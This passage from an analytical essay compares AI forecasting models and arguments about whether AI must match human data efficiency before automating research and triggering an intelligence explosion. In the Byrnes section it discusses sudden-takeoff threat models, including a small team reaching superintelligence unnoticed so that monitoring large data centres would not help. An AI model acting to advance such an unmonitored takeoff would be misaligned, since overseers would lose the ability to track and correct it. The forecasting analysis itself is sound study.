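That discrepancy matters a great deal if the gap in data efficiency is large. The table below applies the growth equation with g fixed at 70% a year. The results are only illustrations, because g changes with research spending in the full model. A 300-fold gain is at the bottom of the range of estimates of the human advantage, and 60,000-fold is roughly what remains of today's gap after allowing for the brain's size. Both calculations assume that computation falls in proportion to the amount of text used.

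| Ceiling on software efficiency | Years to a 300-fold gain | Years to a 60,000-fold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 times the 2025 level | never | never |
| 10,000 times | 13 | never |
| 100,000 times | 11 | 51 |
| 100 million times | 10 | 24 |
| No ceiling | 8 | 16 |

Under both defaults, AI closes a 300-fold gap with human learning efficiency in the second half of the 2030s. If the gap is 60,000-fold, AI takes until the 2070s to close it under the higher default and never does under the lower one.

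### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, mentions the gap in learning efficiency between humans and AI. In its entry for September 2027, thousands of AI researchers study both the brain and machine learning, and they produce a system that is better than any human at AI research and only about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain. If the brain uses as much compute over a lifetime as Cotra estimates, that corresponds to a training run of about 4 × 10^27 operations, only eight times the size of Grok 4's.

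In *AI 2027*, AIs can automate AI research while still learning much less efficiently than people, and they then narrow the gap themselves. The figure of 4,000 refers to compute efficiency. A system could be 4,000 times less compute-efficient than a brain because it needs 4,000 times as much experience, or because it does more computation on the same experience, and the scenario doesn't distinguish between these.

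The same group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced much of the story with equations. It starts from the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and projects when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. After that, research speed depends on AI's coding labour, the computation available for experiments, and research taste (skill at choosing experiments). An update in April 2026 moved the group's forecast dates earlier, mainly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than before.

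The model's milestones all describe what AI can do, such as outperforming the best human researchers, rather than how much data it needs to learn. The documentation says that the model has no explicit term for data and implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. But the two could easily advance at different rates. A company might find a better network design in a month and still need a year to collect expert recordings of some unusual job.

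### How far software could improve

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts after those milestones, when AI is assumed to have fully automated AI research. It estimates that training could then become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching effective limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this gain equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace, though automated researchers might achieve it much faster.

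Epoch's range for the ceiling, by comparison, is 50 to 10^8 times the 2025 level. The two ranges barely overlap, even though Forethought measures from a later starting point, after algorithms have already improved.

Forethought's estimate of the limit goes beyond human learning. It includes a further factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm. One reader reasonably asked why this couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since the known limits of physics hardly constrain it. People have built machines that far outperform muscles and eyes, and the brain evolved to fit in a small skull and run on a limited supply of food. But nobody has yet built anything that learns from experience as well as a child does, so any figure for how much better a machine could do is a guess.

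If closing a data-efficiency gap of 300 to a million times saved computation in proportion, it would use up between a sixth and all of Forethought's range on a logarithmic scale. AI could therefore exhaust the short end of the range by the time it learned as efficiently as a person.

### What estimates of algorithmic progress measure

All these forecasts depend on how quickly algorithms improve, which is where the early ones went wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025, compiled by John Crox. Both forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year.

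The estimates for spending and the price of computation were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which roughly tripled each year instead of growing 1.3 times as predicted. Over five years, that compounds to a gain of about 240 times instead of four. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got a forecast of 2030 instead of 2043.

Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on anything else. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image classifiers. AlexNet set the standard for recognising photographs in 2012, and by 2019 a newer network could match it with 44 times less computation, which means the computation required halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet measure it directly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that later research found the measured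 rate of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the savings.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress still vary a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. Epoch researchers who used many benchmarks to place models on a common scale estimated an annual factor of about 6. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated 16 to 60.

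Scher's figures are so high partly because they measure how quickly later, cheaper models reach a score that a leading model has already reached. A developer in that position can train on the leader's answers and knows that the score is attainable, advantages the leader didn't have. The cost of catching up can therefore fall much faster than the cost of advancing the frontier.

These estimates compare the computation that an older and a newer model need for the same result, so they don't measure data saved. Many different changes can reduce that computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, so training takes fewer operations on the same text. The Chinchilla rule saved computation by training smaller models on more text. Better text also reduces computation. If a developer filters out junk and reaches the old score with a third as many tokens,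 the measurement shows threefold algorithmic progress, although the learner is unchanged. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of the measured gains.

Conversely, some real advances in data efficiency would count as declines. The largest Slowrun result, for instance, would count as at least a 75-fold drop in efficiency, because the model was trained on a small amount of text many times.

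So these trends don't show how fast AI is approaching human data efficiency. At most, they give a lower bound on how long it would take to get there. If all of the progress came from learning more per token, closing a 60,000-fold gap would take ten years at a rate of 3-fold a year, about six years at 6-fold, and three to four years at 16- to 60-fold. If only a quarter of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from learning more per token, each of these figures would be four times as long. The shortest figures are the least relevant, because copying a leading model's answers can't help anyone build the first efficient learner.

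### Closing the gap early, late or never

Davidson's model basically divides a distance by a speed, so it is easy to rerun with different assumptions about learning. The distance is from the operations available at the start of 2027 to his central estimates of the operations needed, which are 10^32 for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 for all of them. Multiplying Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations by 3^5, for five years of better algorithms, gives about 10^29 in mid-2025. Growth of 10.7 times a year brings that to about 4 × 10^30 at the start of 2027.

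The speed has two parts. Computation grows 3.6 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year. Suppose that half of the algorithmic progress comes from learning more per token, so that the 3 is really 1.73 × 1.73. The true share is unknown. If learning per token stops improving in 2027, effective compute grows 3.6 × 1.73, or 6.2 times a year. If researchers then close the gap in one step, effective compute jumps by the size of the gap, G, and goes on growing at 6.2 times a year. Full automation arrives

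(36 − 30.6 − log₁₀ G) / 0.79

years after the start of 2027, or whenever the gap closes, if that is later. The 0.79 is the logarithm of 6.2.

| Learning from data | 20% of tasks | All tasks | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improves on trend | spring 2028 | spring 2032 | 3.9 |
| Stops improving, gap never closes | autumn 2028 | autumn 2033 | 5.0 |
| Gap of 300 closes at the start of 2027 | start of 2027 | summer 2030 | 3.6 |
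| Gap of 60,000 closes at the start of 2027 | start of 2027 | autumn 2027 | 0.7 |
| Gap of either size closes at the start of 2031 | autumn 2028 | start of 2031 | 2.3 |
| Gap closes but saves no computation | autumn 2028 | autumn 2033 | 5.0 |

The dates aren't forecasts, since 10^36 is little more than a guess, but the differences between the rows are informative. If the gap is small, closing it in 2027 instead of 2031 brings full automation forward by only about five months, because a one-off gain has the same effect whenever it comes, as long as it comes before full automation. If the gap is large, closing it those four years earlier brings full automation forward by more than three years.

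The change is also more sudden if the gap closes late than if it never closes. When it closes late, AI gradually takes over more work for two years, then suddenly becomes able to do everything.

In the last row, the better method uses as much extra computation as it saves, and most experiments so far have done worse. In a model with no term for data, such a method has no effect however much text it saves, which can't be right if text is scarce. In the row where the gap never closes, the largest training run of 2033 would use about 2 × 10^31 operations. Compute-optimal training at that scale requires roughly 8,000 trillion tokens, more than 25 times Epoch's estimate of the text stock. That row's dates are therefore probably too early, and a method that saved text without saving computation would be worth much more than the table shows.

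Two other simplifications shift the arithmetic's result in opposite directions. The arithmetic leaves out the way AI speeds up research as it improves. In Davidson's full model, this effect cuts the time between the two milestones by a factor of about 2.5, which is the main reason the model can give 2030 where this arithmetic gives 2032. The arithmetic also assumes that training runs keep growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, which fits Epoch's estimate of what is feasible by 2030 but would be hard to sustain for long afterwards.

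The results depend most on how much compute full automation is assumed to require. If it takes 10^33 operations instead of 10^36, the trend reaches that level in 2029, and even if learning efficiency stopped improving entirely, the delay would be only about eight months. One reader of Davidson's report preferred 3 × 10^29, which the trend passed around the end of 2025. AI still couldn't do all cognitive work then, so that figure looks too low, at least for systems that learn the way today's do.

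### The models side by side

| Model | Is data an input? | Role of human-level learning | Assumed pace of improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | Yes, derived from model size; supply taken for granted | Basis of the lifetime anchor, with 5% probability; a product of costly training in the long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors | Lifetime requirement halves every 3.5 years, and falls at most 100-fold |
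| Davidson, 2023 | No | None | Software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years at first, then speeds up with research |
| *GATE*, 2025 | No, listed as a limitation | One guide to the ceiling on software | 70% a year at first, slowing towards a ceiling of 50 to 10^8 times |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Not as a separate constraint | AI passes human researchers before reaching it | 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain by September 2027 |
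| AI Futures Model, 2025 | No, assumed to keep pace with algorithms | None | No separate rate for learning from data |
| Forethought, 2025 | Not separately | A point on the way to the limit | 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient after AI automates its own research |

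## Arguments about whether automation and takeoff depend on human-level learning

Forecasting models that leave out data as a factor can't show whether AI must learn as efficiently as a person before it transforms the economy. In essays and interviews, people disagree about how much work AI can take over while it still needs far more data than humans do, and about whether such AI could invent a better way to learn.

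### Spreading the cost of training over many users

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI's inefficient learning often doesn't matter commercially. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer wouldn't be worth training, because the reading would take far longer than a career and even a trained programmer can work on only one project at a time. But an AI developer can train a model once and run as many copies as customers want, which spreads a huge training cost over billions of sessions.

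The essay that Byrnes discussed on LessWrong goes further, claiming that AI could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate jobs quickly. On this view, people would keep only work that changes faster than developers can train models to do it and that would cost more to automate than automation would save in wages.

A break-even calculation shows where this holds. Teaching a model a task pays if

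F < (w − c) · H · T

where F is the cost of the data and training, w is the hourly wage saved, and c is the cost of running the model and checking its work for each hour of labour it replaces. H is the number of hours of this work done each year, and T is how many years the skill stays useful.

Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. That rate is the only real price available for this example, and the other inputs are assumptions. If 100 experts each work 200 hours at that rate, the data costs $3 million. Adding $2 million for computation brings F to $5 million. With a wage of $50 an hour and a running cost of $10 an hour, automating the skill has to replace 125,000 hours of work to pay for itself, or about 65 years of one person's full-time work.

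The table applies this to two tasks, each of which takes an employee 200 hours a year. The common task is matching payments to invoices, which 100,000 employees do at many companies. The rare task is valuing a single manufacturer's stock by the company's own method, which ten of its employees do. A person is assumed to need 80 hours of demonstration to learn either task, and a colleague on the ordinary wage can provide it.

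| Data efficiency | Demonstration needed | Cost of teaching | Payback, common task | Payback, rare task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's methods | 20,000 hours | $5 million | 2 days | 63 years |
| 100 times worse than a person | 8,000 hours | $500,000 | 6 hours | 6 years |
| Equal to a person | 80 hours | $5,000 | 3 minutes | 3 weeks |

Data efficiency hardly matters for the common task, but it decides whether automating the rare one makes sense at all. The main obstacle there is time rather than money. The manufacturer's staff do only 2,000 hours of this work a year, so recording 8,000 hours would take four years, and by then the company might well have changed the method. Even a 100-fold gap in data efficiency would therefore keep some jobs from being automated for a long time. The LessWrong essay allows for such cases, but nobody has measured how much office work is this rare.

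Most jobs contain both kinds of work. Patel points out that some, such as a bank teller's, were predictable enough to automate long before modern AI, but software engineers deal every day with problems unlike anything in a model's training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, largely because AI makes their work more valuable. If AI did 30% of an engineer's work, employment would rise as long as customers wanted more than about 1.4 times as much software. If it did 80%, they would have to want more than five times as much. So demand for engineers could easily be higher in 2028, as Patel expects, and still fall a few years later.

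### How Forethought gets from inefficient AI to efficient learning

According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle the harder jobs by automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve data efficiency. Forethought has published the most detailed defence of this plan. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating rate on roughly fixed hardware. Forethought expects this to produce a data-efficient AI that then learns to do the rest of the economy's work. It thinks a data shortage could significantly delay the start of the explosion but is unlikely to stop it once it has begun.

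The explosion starts roughly when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought guesses that the two together would do the work of ten times as many researchers, because they have different strengths. If half of software progress comes from this labour and half from computation, software would advance about three times (√10) as fast as before. AI progress as a whole, which also depends on hardware, would be about twice as fast.

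Forethought expects AI to reach this point while still needing far more data than people do, making up for this weakness with speed, numbers and broad knowledge. This seems likely, since data efficiency is one of AI's weakest areas today. A sceptic might say that some parts of AI research offer too little data to be automated without human-level learning. Forethought replies that people would keep doing those parts, and that AIs working alone could compensate with constant testing and much more reasoning.

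The weakness becomes a bigger problem once the AIs make discoveries. Today's models can use the transformer well because they were trained on millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist, and a few papers written by the AI won't be enough for its successors, which need to see an idea in many contexts before they can use it well. AI might match human researchers on the techniques it inherited but fall behind them on those it invents. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. Developers could overcome it by generating millions of examples of the new technique in use or by improving how models learn, which would take time. They could also avoid it by passing over promising techniques, but that would slow progress too.

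Data quality is another difficulty because data better than the best human work has to come from the AI itself. The AI could, for instance, think about a problem for much longer than usual and then train its successor on the result. Forethought expects this difficulty to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. It also notes that training data in many fields is already close to the best human standard. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

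*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study, funded by Patel, that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields. This supports the view that AI could take over the work. But filtering can't raise data above the best human standard, and the study didn't cover the expert demonstrations that developers use after pretraining.

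### Whether the slowdown could stop the acceleration

In Forethought's example, an explosion without these obstacles takes four months to go from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the obstacles make each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and six weeks. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

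The argument works only if the handicap stays about the same from step to step. With a constant handicap, each step takes ρ times as long as the previous one, where ρ is less than 1. If the handicap grows by a factor of h at every step, the ratio becomes ρh, and progress stops accelerating once h reaches 1/ρ. In the example ρ is a quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple at each step to stop the acceleration, which is hard to believe. But if ρ were 0.8, growth of 25% per step would be enough.

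The handicap might well grow at first. An AI can explain the first technique after the transformer using ideas that people have written about at length, but the fifth might depend on four others that no person has discussed. However, Forethought expects the paradigm tax to disappear once AI can learn new ideas without a human literature, and each improvement in data efficiency brings that point closer. Data problems alone don't seem enough to stop an explosion that would otherwise have been strong, but they might stop a weak one.

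In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is too weak to sustain an intelligence explosion. On his reading of current data, it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger, though he adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. If he is right, there would be no explosion even if Forethought's argument about data is correct.

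Forethought acknowledges that a shortage of compute could stop the acceleration, because some new methods show their advantage only in larger training runs, as the transformer did over the LSTM. If algorithms improved half as fast with training compute held constant, the returns to research might be too low for an explosion. Forethought treats this as a limit on compute and excludes it from its conclusion about data. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help much if improving data efficiency also takes large amounts of compute.

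### Can an inefficient learner invent an efficient one?

This is the least certain step in the argument. One reader of Patel's essay called the plan circular because it relies on systems that can't learn like people to discover how people learn. The plan isn't strictly circular, since evolution can't learn the way an animal does and still produced the human brain by trial and error. Unlike evolution, AI systems doing this research can also read the existing literature, plan experiments and understand why one failed.

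Experiments on data efficiency are also quick to run and score. The largest Slowrun result took at least 10^21 operations, which a hundred modern chips could do in about seven hours. Even if the true figure is five times higher, an automated lab with thousands of chips could run many such experiments a day.

Patel left the question open in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and returned to it in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, because he thinks automated research will compress many years of progress into one.

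Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where AI has gone from failing at school competitions to settling hundreds of open questions within a few years. He accepts that AI has done best on well-defined problems and has rarely opened new fields. But he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't much care about theory. The researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because most of the ingredients were already known. An AI that keeps combining existing ideas might find many such inventions.

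Patel also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This matches the speed-up Forethought associates with the start of an explosion. But the figure covers only well-scoped tasks, so it doesn't show that AIs could run the research without people.

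Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that someone has to define a good measure before an AI can improve on it. A measure that looks sound may stop tracking the real goal once a system is trained to score well on it. Patel answered that general learning ability can be measured in many ways, such as by how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

Tests from 2026 give some support to Wu. GPT-6 Astra outperformed people on the unfamiliar games in *ARC-AGI-3*. Yet Patel complains that models of the same generation can't do his video editor's job, and on *Continual Learning Bench* slightly older models gained little from a series of related tasks. An automated lab could therefore reach human level on the available measures of data efficiency and still lack a new employee's ability to learn on the job. To test for that ability, it would need measures based on months of realistic work, which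 take longer to run.

A reader of Forethought's essay raised a related doubt about research taste. Human researchers keep their taste up to date from a few results, because there are only a few examples of what works at the frontier. If an AI needs thousands, the reader argued, its taste will always lag behind its own discoveries, and an explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, also concludes that better data efficiency will probably require new paradigms.

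It seems more likely than not that AI could make large improvements in data efficiency without already having human-level efficiency, because the problem is unusually easy to break into experiments that a computer can score. It is much less clear that AI could close the whole gap with humans this way, let alone within a year. Slowrun had immediate scoring and a public leaderboard, but its progress still slowed after about a tenfold gain.

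### From the data centre to the rest of the economy

An efficient learning algorithm that AI developed on programming and mathematics might not work in a hospital or a shipping office. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer to new domains much better than the networks they train. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for life on the savannah, yet people can use it to learn string theory.

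These examples are striking but selective, because people remember the algorithms that spread. AlphaZero learns from millions of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear winner, and few jobs offer anything similar. Still, Forethought proposes a sensible way to test whether a learning method works beyond the field it was designed for. Developers could design the method on mathematics and code, then see how quickly it learns specialised accounting software, a large online game or an awkward government computer system. Success on tasks this different would be good evidence that the method would also work in most offices.

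The learner would then need data from each occupation. Forethought proposes recording 1,000 people for four months, which gives 333 years of experience, and rounds this down to 300. At 160 working hours a month, the recordings would total 640,000 hours. If people hear and read 2,000 words an hour, the recordings would contain about 1.7 billion tokens of language, far more than any one employee ever encounters, plus everything on the screens and cameras.

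But 333 years of work recorded over four months would show less about long-term results than a long career does. The recordings would cover many rare problems, since an event that happens to each employee once in 50 years would appear about seven times. But recordings from June to September would miss most of the work of preparing December year-end accounts, and no four-month recording would show whether a new hire was still a good choice two years later. Interviews and old records could fill some of these gaps. To learn skills that depend on seeing slow results, the AI would still have to wait or rely on other people's accounts of what happened.

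Companies also have to agree to share their records, and most currently refuse because the records help set them apart from competitors. Forethought expects this to change once AI can do far more with the records. A developer could offer a company more than all its expected future earnings, perhaps in shares, and still make a profit. It could also train an AI that works only for that company. Once one firm in an industry accepted such a deal, its rivals would find it hard to refuse one.

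A footnote to the essay gives an example of how bargaining could still fail. Three companies each sell one sandwich ingredient (bread, butter or cheese), and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the one missing ingredient and can take $4 of the $5. Every company would rather be the one that refuses, so it's possible that none of them will sell. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is.

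It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. That seems plausible for software and advertising. The change would probably take much longer in hospitals, courts and public administration, where rivals can't easily drive a slow adopter out of business and customers' confidentiality adds legal difficulties.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

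Steven Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that researchers will instead discover a kind of algorithm similar to the brain's, and that takeoff will follow very suddenly.

His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar layers, and he thinks they all run one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The algorithm has to be fairly simple because the genome is small. It is also extremely general, since eight billion human brains of roughly the same design have learned every job in the economy. A copy of an AI of this kind could learn an occupation such as industrial design by itself, so developers wouldn't need to collect data for each one.

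Byrnes also thinks the algorithm would need very little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, despite having 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. He guesses that training from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. If the comparison is with Chinchilla, that is about 6 × 10^20 operations, which 170 data-centre chips could do in less than three hours.

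If training takes so little compute, researchers could test improvements very quickly. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that getting from a system that merely looks promising to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* has AIs do millions of person-years of work to make the same progress. One small team could do 30 person-years of research before anyone else noticed, even if the AI did nothing to improve itself. Tens of thousands of groups would have enough hardware, so monitoring the largest data centres wouldn't help much. Byrnes suggests that human-level AI is probably still 5 to 25 years away.

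The genome and the cortex are good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists and isn't enormously complicated. They are weaker evidence that it would be cheap to run on ordinary chips, and weaker still that it would go from unimpressive to superhuman in 30 person-years. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where success would be very profitable, but he cites wheeled suitcases as an example of an idea that took people a surprisingly long time to adopt.

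The best objection to the idea that takeoff would be sudden seems to come from a commenter on Byrnes's essay. A new algorithm would probably work badly at first, and companies with big clusters could compensate with more computation. Grok 4's training run was almost a million times larger than the one Byrnes has in mind, so a version of the algorithm that wasted 99.99% of its computation would still fit within a run of that size. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That would give some warning, though a year is very little time to prepare.

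### The reply that saving data costs computation

The LessWrong essay disputes the idea that an AI that learns from little data would need little hardware. It attributes most of the human advantage to prior experience, the brain's size, and learning from imagined or replayed events. Engineers can imitate all of these, but mostly by doing more computation for each real example. The essay's author thinks that training a human-level AI will take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics card could provide.

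As a rough estimate, training on 99% less data could take almost ten times as much compute. Suppose a developer cut 40 trillion training tokens to 400 billion by making 960 passes over the data, the number the largest Slowrun result needed. A model of the same size would then process 384 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. During a software intelligence explosion, this extra training would compete for chips with the AI systems doing the research.

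Byrnes answered that no existing algorithm, however much hardware it has, could spend 18 years exploring simulated worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours, as a teenager can. If one could, he thinks, someone would have used it instead of spending years building self-driving cars. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing. But he gave a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, on a computer with over 1,000 times more memory than a Tesla's.

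Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, roughly a fifth of the time a 16-year-old has been awake. If the experiment worked, it would show that ordinary methods plus computation can close most of this gap. Nobody has run it, and the evidence so far supports both the essay's claim about what today's data savings require and Byrnes's claim that something important is missing.

### Bouchard's case for a long delay

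Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current methods lack something fundamental, but expects that lack to keep human-level AI far away. In late 2025 Bouchard put the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand.

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, not a large collection of slowly learned skills. For example, Bouchard calculates that DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much play as a professional. (The LessWrong essay estimates 13,300 years of practice instead of Bouchard's 60,000, which would reduce the ratio to about 600.) AlphaStar reached the top league but then stopped improving. Some players suspected that the same few hundred opponents had met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses; AlphaStar, however, couldn't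 learn theirs. Bouchard thinks most jobs change as these opponents did, and research changes more than almost any other.

Many skills are also rarely recorded. Therapists don't record most of their sessions, for privacy reasons, and even professors of clinical psychology struggle to find examples for their students. An AI that needs thousands of times as many examples as a student could never get enough. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it is consistent with the break-even case, in which AI can't learn the rare task because the recordings don't exist.

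Later results have weakened other parts of Bouchard's argument. Bouchard wrote that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, and took this as evidence that they can barely generalise. OpenAI has since released hundreds of mathematical results from its models, although it warns that the ones without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. The gains on *ARC-AGI-3* also show that AI can adapt to some unfamiliar situations with little experience. Both results make odds of a thousand to one look far too confident, though neither refutes the claim that AI learns jobs inefficiently.

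The conclusion also doesn't follow from the gap alone, because, as Bouchard admits, nobody can say whether an unsolved scientific problem will take one year or forty. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years lies mostly after 2032, so he and Bouchard disagree less about dates than about what happens once someone solves the problem.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested a position between the two. Language models might reach a limited kind of general intelligence through scale alone but still learn deep skills slowly, so there would be no rapid takeoff until someone solved data efficiency. Companies could then apply the solution to their largest models within about a year, as they did with reinforcement learning in 2025. This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. It implies years of widespread but incomplete automation, followed by a sudden change at a time nobody could predict.

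### Observations that would favour each view

| View | Would favour it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wasteful training is enough for most office work | Companies automate whole jobs while each new skill still takes thousands of expert hours | AI does most of the routine work, but companies keep hiring people for the rest |
| AI research can produce an efficient learner (Forethought) | Automated labs find growing data savings on fixed hardware, and the methods also work on unfamiliar software | AI writes nearly all research code, but data savings come no faster than before |
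| A brain-like algorithm brings sudden takeoff (Byrnes) | A small group's new method learns several unrelated skills from human amounts of experience on a few chips | The new method improves gradually over several years and needs large clusters throughout |
| Data savings cost computation (the LessWrong essay) | Each further saving needs a larger training run | One method cuts both data and computation a hundredfold |
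| The gap puts human-level AI far off (Bouchard) | Results on long sequences of realistic work stay flat while models get much larger | AI learns a changing job from a few months of ordinary experience |

Some of these observations would come too late to be useful. Byrnes expects almost no visible progress before the breakthrough, so a decade without it would be only weak evidence against his view. Forethought's view is easier to check, because researchers could already measure how much data efficiency improves each year for a fixed amount of computation.

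Two forecasters have made predictions that can be tested sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla constants. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam by next year. Many of those games take a person dozens of hours to finish, so they would test learning over much longer periods than the small puzzles in *ARC-AGI-3*, if the AI hadn't practised on them beforehand.
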